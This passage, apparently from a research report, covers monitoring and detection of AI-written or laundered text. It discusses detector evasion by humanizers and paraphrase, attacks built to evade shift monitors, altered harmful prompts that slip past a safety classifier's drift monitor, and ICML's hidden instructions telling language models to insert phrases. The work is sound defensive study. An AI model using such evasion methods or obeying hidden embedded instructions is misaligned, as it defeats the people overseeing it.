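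Ordinary paraphrase produces a weaker form of the same pattern. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased comments without trying to evade anything, AUROC fell by 0.12 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.11 for Binoculars but rose slightly for StyleDetect. Even an AUROC below chance (0.5) can have an innocent cause. When Wang and colleagues asked two 2026 models to rewrite 38 passages of federal agency text in a stereotypical AI style, the AUROC was 0.37 for Binoculars and 0.39 for Fast-DetectGPT.

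Disagreement between commercial detectors is no more dependable. Karr and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between Pangram and GPTZero, kappa fell from at least 0.50 before humanizing to about 0.2 afterwards, even though the two disagreed less often on the AI rewrites. Before humanizing, Pangram's flag rate on these rewrites was about 25 percentage points higher than GPTZero's, so they disagreed on at least a quarter of them. Afterwards, each missed at least 96%, so they disagreed on at most 8%. Kappa was low because two detectors that flag almost nothing would agree most of the time by chance.

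In the peer-review study by Saha and colleagues, the same company's humanizing tool had the opposite effect, hiding many more AI-written reviews from Pangram than from GPTZero. An operator who wants to treat disagreement between two monitors as a sign that a rewrite was aimed at one of them needs to score ordinary paraphrases and translations with the same versions of both, and repeat the comparison when either one changes.

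### Rewritten human text and rewritten AI text

All these traces concern how a text was rewritten, but an operator usually also wants to know whether a person or an AI wrote the original. Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, built a test that separates AI rewriting of human-written text, which they call authorship obfuscation, from AI rewriting of AI-written text, which they call plagiarism evasion. They treat both as attacks.

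The labels imply a motive that the texts don't show. A scientist who has a chatbot improve her own paragraph produces rewritten human text, and so does a student who copies a classmate's essay and has a chatbot disguise it. Under a rule that permits polishing, the scientist has done nothing wrong, but the student has plagiarized regardless of any rule on AI. Someone who has one chatbot write a paragraph and another reword it has broken the polishing rule, even if the rewording was only meant to clarify it. All three would be violations only under a complete ban on AI.

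Zha and colleagues started with 16,233 human-written texts, had models generate matching AI texts, and ran both kinds through AI paraphrasers. They then tested 11 detectors on several sorting tasks. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors, which judged one text at a time.

| Task | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten human text against rewritten AI text | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
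| Untouched human text against AI text rewritten three times | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Zha and colleagues conclude that detectors can identify rewritten AI text but do poorly on rewritten human text. The claim about AI text rests largely on RADAR, since the other detectors did little better than chance on either task. In the second task, only one side of the comparison had been paraphrased, so a detector that only recognised AI paraphrasing would still do well. The first task removes that shortcut, and RADAR's result drops to 0.63. If rewriting is common among the people a monitor covers, the first task is much closer to what the monitor has to do. The test used short texts, and longer documents might be easier to separate.

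### From a tool to a purpose

A trace usually shows, at most, which tool someone used. A humanizer is better evidence of purpose than a translation program, because its makers sell it as a way to affect detectors. But the user may have had a different detector in mind from the one that flagged the text. Masrour and colleagues point out that some humanizers are aimed at marketers who want their blog posts to get past search engines. A company could humanize an article for that reason and later submit it to a publisher that runs its own detector.

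Some people also humanize writing that no AI produced. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* reports that some users of humanizers say they do not use AI in their work and only want to avoid a false accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes the fear of false flags among writers who submit work to editors and could lose jobs or their reputation. These are self-reports, and someone hiding AI authorship might say the same thing.

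But the error rates make such accounts believable. When Karr and colleagues had a model refine abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the results. It flagged under 4% of the AI rewrites after humanizing. An author who had used AI only to improve her wording could greatly reduce her risk of being flagged by using a tool meant for cheats. The motive would be stronger in theology than in chemistry, because Pangram flagged 27% of the unmodified theology abstracts from those years but only 2% of the chemistry ones, though some of the authors may have used AI. Humanizing can also backfire, as it did with GPTZero in the peer-review study.

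Traces of a humanizer are therefore better evidence that someone wanted a lower score than that they had AI authorship to hide. How much these traces should add to an operator's suspicion depends partly on how many honest writers use the same tool. Finding no traces does not clear a writer. The consultant in Lyon used only a translation program and a chatbot, so his page would contain no trace of a humanizer.

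## Noticing a shift across many outputs

A single page from the consultant in Lyon may contain no evidence of what he did, but an operator who scores thousands of texts can also look for changes across all of them. Many such changes are innocent. Suppose a university's detector flags 14% of innocent translated essays and 1% of other innocent essays. Nobody cheats in March or April, but a new exchange programme raises the share of translated essays from 5% in March to 25% in April.

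| Essays | March: number | March: flagged | April: number | April: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 500 | 70 (14%) | 2,500 | 350 (14%) |
| Other | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 7,500 | 75 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 165 (1.65%) | 10,000 | 425 (4.25%) |

Counting flags within each group shows that neither rate has changed and the whole increase comes from the larger number of translations. A dean who saw only the bottom row might conclude that cheating had more than doubled. An operator who has already measured the false-positive rate for each permitted change knows what rate to expect in each row.

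The same total could have a different cause. If 70 of 500 translations had again been flagged in April, but so had 355 of the other 9,500 essays, the bottom row would still show 425. The rate among untranslated essays would then have risen from 1% to 3.7%, which the exchange programme could not explain. The students might have switched to another chatbot, the detector's maker might have updated it, or more students might have had AI write their essays.

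With a watermark check, more translation would instead lower the total, because translation erases the mark. An operator who looked only at the total might think people had stopped using AI.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Rates also vary by chance. With 500 translated essays a month and a true rate of 14%, the measured rate will typically fall between about 12.4% and 15.6%. A statistical test can allow for this, but an operator who repeats the test every week will eventually get a false alarm. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) requires a useful monitor to keep false alarms rare however long it runs and to detect a shift quickly whenever it comes.

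A method called testing by betting meets the first requirement. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets, one text at a time, against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are fair, so if the claim is true, the bettor cannot expect to gain. For example, the bettor might believe that the flag rate has risen from 1.65% to 4.25%.

- If the detector flags the next essay, the bettor's money is multiplied by 4.25/1.65, or about 2.58.
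- If it does not, the money is multiplied by 95.75/98.35, or about 0.974.

At the old rate, these two outcomes average out to exactly 1. At the new rate, the money grows by about 1.5% per essay and takes about 320 essays to reach $100.

The operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α dollars, where α is the chance of a false alarm that the operator will accept. For α = 1%, that is $100. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, guarantees that if nothing changes, the chance of ever reaching that sum is at most α. This is because if more than 1 in 100 such bettors reached $100 and stopped, the average wealth of all the bettors would be more than the $1 each started with, which fair bets do not allow.

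In the essay example, a bet on the total would probably raise an alarm in April. The alarm would be correct, since the flag rate has changed, but it would not be evidence of cheating. Separate bets on translated essays and on all other essays would have no expected gain, because neither group's rate has moved. Setting α at 0.5% for each bet limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%.

The guarantee assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, simulated a betting test on the scores of four programs that screen prompts for harmful content. When the test used the true average score, it gave a false alarm in at most 0.8% of streams of 500 scores. When it used an average estimated from 500 earlier scores, the false alarm rate rose to between 1.0% and 4.5%, depending on the program.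 Using a larger sample of earlier scores lowered the rate again.

A long quiet period before a change delays the alarm. The bettor in the essay example typically loses about 1% per ordinary essay, so after 1,000 of them almost nothing is left of the dollar. If the rate then rises to 4.25%, the alarm takes about 1,050 essays instead of 320. A common remedy is to bet a new dollar at every text and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This speeds up detection but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. A threshold of $100 now guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 texts, so an operator who wants an average wait of at least 20,000 texts has to set the threshold at $20,000.

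Operators who do not know how the rate will change can bet on ranks instead. The program ranks each new score among earlier ones, and if nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Standard versions add each new text to the comparison sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, these added texts make later ones look less unusual. If students adopt a new chatbot in April, their April essays help make the May essays look normal. The paper's method keeps the comparison sample fixed and adjusts the bets to preserve the guarantee.

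### Adapting to mild shifts

An operator may not want an alarm every time the mix of texts changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts to mild shifts and raises an alarm when it cannot adjust. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. No alarm is needed if the hospital starts to admit more young adults, whom the program already handles well. But if new patients are much older than those the program learned from, or a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the program needs retraining.

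WATCH works as follows:

1. One bet concerns only the inputs, such as the patients' ages. It gains if the mix of patients changes.
2. The main bet concerns the program's errors, the differences between its predictions and what happened to the patients.
3. When the first bet passes a set level, WATCH starts to reweight the old cases so that they resemble the new mix. A kind of patient that has become twice as common counts double.
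4. The main bet continues against the reweighted cases. It gains only if the new mix does not explain the errors, and a large enough gain raises the alarm.

In the essay example, translations became five times as common in April, and other essays about 0.79 times as common. Reweighting the March essays by those factors predicts a flag rate of 4.25%, exactly what the detector produced, so the bettor has nothing to gain.

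Comparing the two bets also helps diagnose an alarm. If both have gained, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main bet has gained, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on predictions of medical spending, where the mix of people changed harmlessly after the 500th case. A standard betting monitor raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. In a test on photographs, they brightened a growing share of the images by a growing amount. The standard monitor reacted even to the mildest version, while WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe, when about 70% of the images were altered.

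On three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. An earlier method, which tracks how often predictions miss, needed 537, 603 and 803. Both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm. The standard betting monitor was just as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

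All this assumes that the operator learns the true outcome for each new case, that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same during a mild shift, and that the weights are accurate. The first assumption is hard to meet when monitoring AI text, because a university, for example, rarely learns who wrote an essay, whereas a hospital eventually learns whether a patient had sepsis.

Accurate weights may also be hard to get for text. Leong tried a similar kind of reweighting, though not WATCH itself, on the four screening programs. For three of them, the method gave every old example the same minimum weight, which amounts to no reweighting, and the failure was not visible in the output. Compressing each text's numerical representation to 32 numbers fixed the problem for both programs where Leong tested this with a real shift.

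The paper's mathematics also needed a correction, because the first four versions left out a condition of the general guarantee: new data may depend on earlier data but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experimental results stand.

### Free text and a clinical AI scribe

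The monitors described so far need someone to decide in advance which number to track. This is difficult for free text, because a narrow measure can miss an unexpected change and a broad one reacts slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises its bet as texts arrive. Before each new text, a program uses the earlier ones to estimate when a change may have happened and what it was, and trains a small classifier to tell "before" from "after". The bet then gains or loses depending on how much the next text looks like "after", compared with a calibration set of texts known to predate any change.

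The program never uses the calibration set to choose its bets, which keeps them approximately fair. The method stakes a new dollar at every text, so it controls the average wait for a false alarm but not the chance of ever having one. Strictly, that guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, but in simulations a set of 30 texts was enough.

In one version, a language model turns the guesses into yes-or-no questions. The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The program soon began checking whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere, and it detected the change faster than every other monitor except one that was given the exact difference in advance.

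They also applied the method to an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct, and its vendor had updated the model in February 2026 without explaining what was different. The researchers compared doctors' edits before and after the update, using 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before it and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The versions that used numerical representations of the whole text did best, probably because the update had altered the drafts' overall structure.

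The questions were more useful for working out what had changed. The table shows the average share of notes for which the answer was yes.

| Subject of the question | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal by the doctor | 79% | 60% |
| Additions or corrections to clinical content | 56% | 61% |

Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were better organised and contained less unnecessary information. The small rise in clinical corrections is harder to interpret. The new model may have made more clinical errors, or doctors who had less to delete may have read the rest more carefully.

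Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues knew the date of this update, and they measured false alarms on the reviews but not on the clinical notes. They warn that a language model may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the result. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, because if its provider replaces it without notice, the answers may change even though the texts have not.

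A university could use such a monitor to learn that its students' essays had started to read like translations. The monitor wouldn't show that an exchange programme had caused the change, so the university would have to learn that from someone who knew about the programme.

### A benign shift and a known attack on images

These methods look for any change, or for changes that make predictions worse. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared a benign shift directly with an attack that makes tiny changes to a photograph to make an image classifier mislabel it. USAD compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the images are spread in the classifier's internal representation and how that representation changes when the program adds random noise to each image.

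The researchers used CIFAR-10.1 for the benign shift. It is a newer collection of photographs in the same categories as the classifier's training images. For the attack, they changed each pixel in images from the original collection by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. Each batch contained 50 images. They reported the two measures separately.

| Measure | Benign batches flagged at the default threshold | Attacked batches caught at the default threshold | Attacked batches caught when 1% of benign batches are flagged |
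|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |

The default threshold was meant for batches with no shift at all, so it flagged too many benign ones. Raising it until only 1% of the benign batches exceeded it barely reduced detection.

This was an easy case for several reasons. The attack was already known, and it affects both measures because it pushes images towards the point where the classifier changes its answer. There is no reason to expect the same effect from a new set of ordinary photographs. The researchers also had examples of the benign shift when they set the threshold, whereas an operator may later encounter a different one. Text laundering may not have any such effect, since the consultant's page from Lyon can be identical to the assistant's.

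Detection also became harder when the attacker took the test into account. In a separate experiment, an attack designed to keep the spread measure low cut that measure's detection rate from 100% to 61% for batches of 50 images. The two measures combined still caught every such batch, but a different attack designed to evade both succeeded more than half the time.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues state that their test checks whether two sets of images differ, not whether the difference is hostile. A benign shift that changed the spread of the images as much as an attack does would trigger the same alarm.

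### When a misled classifier's scores look normal

A drift monitor that tracks a classifier's scores can miss inputs that mislead the classifier, because those inputs get the scores of ordinary ones. Leong showed this with safety classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much.

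Leong streamed harmless prompts through several classifiers, followed by 22 harmful inputs altered to make one classifier rate them as safe. The misled classifier's drift monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. A different classifier gave the same inputs an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the harmless prompts, and its drift monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

The 40 runs reused the same 22 inputs, so 14 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often a second classifier would help. The test program also cut off long inputs, which removed the alteration from four of the 22. The alarms do not show that the second classifier recognised an attempt to mislead. Its monitor compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so unaltered harmful prompts would probably have raised the scores too.

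Harmless variety caused false alarms in the same study. Leong set the threshold for one classifier's drift monitor using prompts from a single source, then tested it on harmless prompts from five, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Operators should therefore expect false alarms when users start doing something new and legitimate, such as writing fiction, until the reference texts include examples of it.

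### A few laundered texts among many

The April table would look the same if there were no exchange programme and the 2,000 extra translations came from students who had AI write their essays and translated them to avoid the detector. This assumes the detector would flag those essays at the same 14% rate. An operator can use a change in the stream to decide when to investigate and which group to look at, but needs other evidence to explain it.

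Timing can help, as it does with essays that cluster just below an announced threshold. If translations multiplied in the week after the university announced it would give no verdict on them, some students were probably reacting to the rule, though it would be impossible to tell from the numbers which ones.

Small-scale laundering may not noticeably change the stream. Zhou, Tian and colleagues mixed attacked images into batches of clean ones, using a stronger attack than in the test against a benign shift. The table shows how often the combined test raised an alarm.

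| Share of images attacked | Batches of 50 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

When 2% of the images were attacked, the test flagged batches only slightly more often than the roughly 5% of the time it should by chance. Halving the share of attacked images halves the difference between the batch and the reference set, but random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Detecting half the share therefore takes about four times as many images. The reference set has to grow too. Here it stayed at 100 images, which is partly why larger batches helped so little.

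Leong found a similar limit in simulated streams of classifier scores. When new inputs were mixed in at a constant rate, the drift monitor detected them in at least 80% of streams only if they made up a fifth of the traffic. Two methods that add up small deviations over time reached that detection rate when new inputs made up 4% of the traffic, but only after more than 900 inputs. On the varied harmless prompts, however, one of these methods raised a false alarm on practically every stream in one run and on about 7% in another.

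Suppose that 20 of the 2,500 translated essays in April are laundered. If the detector flags them at the same rate as the rest, the expected number of flags stays at 350. Even if it flags none of them, the expected number falls only to about 347, and the actual number typically varies by about 17 through chance alone.

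## Judging a single case and choosing a response

An operator who has explained a change across thousands of texts may still have to decide what to do about one of them. The right decision depends on both the text's score and how common laundering is. In an example with invented numbers, a monitor receives 10,000 texts and tests each one for signs of rewriting.

| Texts | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
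|---|---|---|---|
| Laundered | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Rewritten for innocent reasons | 4,000 | 80% | 3,200 |
| Untouched | 5,500 | 1% | 55 |
| All | 10,000 | | 3,705 |

Only 450 of the 3,705 flagged texts, about 12%, are laundered. The test is good at finding rewritten texts, but most people who rewrite a text have nothing to hide. Improving the test would not raise the 12%, because a perfect one would flag all 4,500 rewritten texts and no others, and 11% of those are laundered.

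### Adding independent evidence

To get much beyond 12%, the operator needs evidence that is more common among launderers than among other people who rewrite. Suppose the company behind a public detector keeps records of its users, and these show that 40% of launderers tested several versions of their text there before submitting it, compared with 2% of everyone else. A record of such testing is then 20 times as likely if the text is laundered.

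The odds that a flagged text is laundered start at 450 to 3,255, or about 0.138 to 1. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.76 to 1, a probability of about 73%. Counting gives the same answer. 40% of the 450 laundered texts is 180, and 2% of the 3,255 innocent ones is about 65, so 180 of these 245 texts, or 73%, are laundered.

This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group. In particular, it assumes that innocent people whose texts were flagged are no more likely to have tried a detector than other innocent people. That could easily be false. Someone who polished an essay with AI has more reason than someone who wrote unaided to fear a false flag, and therefore to check. If all 190 innocent texts with a record of detector use (2% of 9,500) are among the flagged ones, the operator finds the record for 180 laundered texts and 190 innocent ones, and the probability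 is only 49%.

In the worst case, the second piece of evidence repeats the first. A different rewriting test that flagged the same 3,705 texts would leave the probability at 12%, even if its makers had shown it to be very accurate. Operators can guard against this by measuring how often the second evidence appears among innocent texts that the first test has already flagged.

### Drafts, declarations and interviews

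Drafts are often the easiest outside evidence to get. The assistant in Lyon can hand over the English report, and the operator can score that instead. A version history can also show whether a text was entered sentence by sentence or appeared all at once, but neither pattern is conclusive. Many people write in one program and paste into another, and a cheat can retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

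Authors can also keep a record of their AI use. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes software that logs each request to a model, along with hashes of the prompt and the response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. An author can publish the log without revealing the manuscript, and anyone who later receives the text can check that it matches. However, the log can't rule out that the author also used another chatbot without recording it.

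A declaration of AI use gives the operator a statement to check. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires authors to disclose their use of language models and rejects papers with extensive undisclosed use. Showing that a declaration was false is usually easier than showing why someone rewrote a text, but some false declarations are honest mistakes about what counts as AI.

An operator can also ask the author about the text. When ten papers at the journal *TMLR* were heading for rejection in August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief, invited their authors to talk to him. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, one author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah met the authors for the other seven papers, and in three cases they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for. The journal rejected all ten papers.

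Shah had picked papers that already looked bad, so the trial does not show how often honest authors would fail. An honest author might fail because of nerves or because a co-author did the mathematics. Passing also proves little about who wrote a text, since the consultant in Lyon could study his report the night before and explain every recommendation in it.

### Detector queries and account patterns

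A person who submits successive versions of a text to a detector, with the score falling each time, is probably trying to lower it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a company running a detection service could search earlier queries for this pattern, limit the number of queries, or admit only verified users such as teachers. The pattern is unusually direct evidence of intent, because it shows what the person did in response to a monitor. It is not evidence that AI wrote the text, since some students check and reword essays they wrote themselves. An operator who uses someone else's detector will rarely have the query records needed to see it.

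Repeated flags on one account can add less evidence than they seem to. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of polished texts and its errors are independent, it will flag both of two polished texts by the same innocent person in about one in 1,100 cases. If the person's style causes the errors, it could flag both in almost 3% of cases.

### Searching a provider's log by meaning

A company that runs a chatbot can store everything the chatbot writes. Krishna and colleagues proposed searching this log for the source of a suspect text:

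1. The provider stores each output with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone submits a suspect text, a program computes the same kind of list for it.
3. The program finds the closest stored output and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

Paraphrasing changes an answer's words more than its meaning, so a paraphrased answer should be easier to match to its original in a log than to detect by its watermark. In a test on long answers from a small model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, searching a log of 3,000 answers by meaning found 87.7% of the heavily paraphrased ones, while a watermark check found 55.8%. BM25, an ordinary search-engine method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, found 97.8%.

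Krishna and colleagues then ran BM25 on larger logs. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text based on Wikipedia. A bigger log is more likely to contain something that resembles an innocent text on the same subject. At its June 2025 traffic of about 2.6 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would produce 15 million replies in about eight minutes. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only the period when students were working on an assignment, but two weeks would still cover about 36 billion replies. They expected that only a provider could test a log of even a billion outputs.

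The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce this method's detection accuracy by 75%. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists searching stored outputs as an effective defence against paraphrase, but relies on earlier research for this. Translation is also a problem for BM25, because a French page shares few words with its English source. To match translations, the provider would need a representation of meaning that works across languages.

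A match also needs interpreting. If a student asks a chatbot to polish an essay she wrote, the log will contain an output almost identical to what she hands in. The provider would have to look at her prompt to tell whether the chatbot wrote the essay or only polished it.

The privacy risk is considerable, because even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about other people's conversations. A rival could write a paragraph about a suspected merger, submit it, and learn whether somebody had recently asked a chatbot to draft something similar. Krishna and colleagues propose admitting only trusted users under an agreement, limiting queries and removing private details. These measures reduce the risk, but the provider still has to keep conversations that its users may want it to delete.

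An operator cannot assume that such a log exists. The first draft of the European code of practice required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final version makes both optional. Models that people run on their own computers leave no central log. Where a log exists, a court may be the best place to use it. The 2023 survey suggests that parties to a case could ask for access, which would let the consultant's client search for one report without opening the log to everybody.

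### The NeurIPS position papers

In June 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, rejected 178 of its 969 submissions for breaking its AI rule. Authors could use AI for copy-editing and similar minor changes, but people had to write the substance of the final paper. NeurIPS (2026) explains how the organisers combined other evidence with each paper's Pangram score, which was the share of its passages that Pangram flagged.

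| Score | Additional evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80–90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved they had followed the rule |

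Pangram normally judges passages of 250 to 350 words, so a few AI sentences might get a whole page flagged. As a precaution, the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words, which reduced the share of submissions scoring 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%. They also ran Pangram at its normal setting on 159 papers from a conference held before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%.

They did not report a test on whole papers that people had written and AI had only copy-edited, the case that matters most under this rule. They tried permitted kinds of editing on ten 100-word passages, and Pangram flagged none. That would happen about a third of the time even if its true error rate on such passages were 10%. Saha and colleagues could not confirm that errors in different passages of a paper are independent, and the rejections are much harder to defend if they are not. deBoer's *I Wouldn't Say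 Pangram is Broken* gives some reason to doubt their independence. In his informal tests, Pangram's verdict on a passage could change completely when he put it in different surroundings.

The second row of the table has a similar weakness. If an author's style misled Pangram on one paper, the same style could mislead it on the next, and the organisers would have counted one error as two pieces of evidence.

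The 123 authors in the last row could appeal by supplying a version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper, then show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The rule quoted in the announcement was that authors should declare their AI use. It included no instruction to keep old versions, so an honest author might have had none to send. The 178 normally could not appeal, even if they had kept every draft.

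NeurIPS acknowledges that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the rule. It argues that the burden of telling them apart should not fall on reviewers, and that people who use AI heavily should keep records.

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, examines whether such rejections reach the right people. In her example, 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% let AI do much of both the thinking and the writing, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so two thirds of flagged papers come from authors who left much of the thinking to AI. Whether to reject on the flag alone depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

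reject if P > W / (W + M)

Here P is the probability that a flagged paper is one the conference wants to keep out, W is how bad it is to wrongly reject a paper, and M is how bad it is to wrongly let one through. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as wrongly letting a paper through, the threshold is 2/3, which is exactly the value of P. If the last group makes up 25% of authors and the first 35%, P falls to 62% and the flag is no longer enough to justify rejection.

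Hullman stresses that she made up these shares. Her example still shows the difference between the conference's rule and its purpose. Authors who had AI write up their own ideas had broken the NeurIPS rule, so rejecting their papers was not a detection error, but the conference may have lost some good arguments as a result.

### ICML's hidden instructions

ICML used a method that hardly depends on base rates. Its 2026 reviewers worked under one of two rules, and one of these banned language models entirely. The organisers assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either rule was fine. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they checked compliance:

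1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the instruction.

The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged any review covered by the ban. False flags are so unlikely that a flag is convincing even if cheating is rare.

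They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

The method misses many violations. In tests, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but its existence was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could delete the phrases or have another model rewrite the review. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only careless people who paste a model's output straight into the form. An operator therefore could not use the count to estimate how many reviewers broke the rule.

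They also say they are not judging anyone's intentions. They did not need to, because the rule banned using a language model for any reason, and the phrases proved that the reviewers had used one. The penalty is harder to defend where it fell on co-authors, who lost a paper because of a review they had not written.

NeurIPS later hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review, to catch reviewers who uploaded them to chatbots, and some researchers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap which presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. The trap also misled Auer, who saw the instruction after converting a paper to Word, assumed the authors had planted it to cheat, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding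 the same thing in a second paper, but other reviewers may not have. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the authors.

Nihar Shah, who led both the ICML check and the *TMLR* trial, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. His reply addresses the complaint about trust better than the one about mistakes.

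ICML's error rate also may not apply to other conferences. According to The Transmitter, one of the phrases used at NeurIPS was "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer might well write. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases were also the same, NeurIPS lacked the random selection that made an accidental match so unlikely at ICML.

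### Responding to effect or to intent

An operator can treat any text that no longer carries a readable signal as unverified, regardless of who changed it or why. The assistant's page and the consultant's then get the same treatment, and the policy also covers texts that the monitor misses because of innocent rewriting. But people who translate or polish their work for good reasons have to do more to get it accepted, and many of them will be writing in a second language.

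An AI developer who waited for proof of intent before rechecking a model's output would let dangerous output through, because such proof is slow and expensive to get and often unavailable. The opposing view is that a response should depend on intent, because it is wrong to punish someone for an edit that happened to defeat a monitor. Chinese law and the European code take this approach when they prohibit people from removing marks.

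Hullman's formula helps show why both views can be right. Suppose a coding agent, a model that works on software by itself, asks to delete some files, and its reasoning is in a shorthand that the monitor cannot follow. The developer can hold the request and have the agent explain its reasoning in full sentences. If missing a problem is 50 times as bad as making a needless check, the developer should check whenever the probability of a problem is above 1/51, or about 2%. The 12% from the rewriting test would be well above that threshold, and the developer would not have accused anyone if the agent's plan turned out to be harmless.

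If a wrongful finding of misconduct is twenty times as bad as a missed offence, the threshold for making a finding is 20/21, or about 95%, and even the 73% falls well short. A wrongful finding can also do lasting harm. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that the conference will record the names of people it finds in violation of its ethics rules and may pass them to other conferences and journals that ask.

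The rule also determines what the operator has to prove. ICML had to prove that a reviewer had used a language model, while an operator who alleges laundering has to prove that someone meant to defeat a monitor. An institution that cannot realistically prove purpose can ban the act instead, but only if it tells people beforehand and accepts that some of those it punishes meant no harm.

Labeling work "unverified" can still harm the person who wrote it. The 123 position papers were in effect unverified, and they faced rejection unless their authors could produce evidence within two weeks. A university that gives unverified essays a zero is punishing students without proof, whereas it would only be checking if it offered them a short conversation about the essay instead.

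### From rescoring to sanctions

An operator can start with the cheapest response and move to a more serious one only when the evidence supports it.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the person is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise a copy and score it again | None, so the operator can do this to every text | None, if the normalisation suits the language |
| Request the original or earlier drafts | Signs of rewriting, or a text that the monitor cannot score reliably | A little time, and some loss of privacy |
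| Mark as unverified | No original, or an original that cannot be scored either | Delay, and suspicion if readers take the label to mean "AI-written" |
| Human review | A high score on a threshold set for that kind of change, or outside evidence such as a false declaration | Stress, and several hours of work for both sides |
| Sanction | Proof of the act that the rule forbids, and of purpose if the rule requires it, after the person has had a chance to reply | A lost paper, degree or job |

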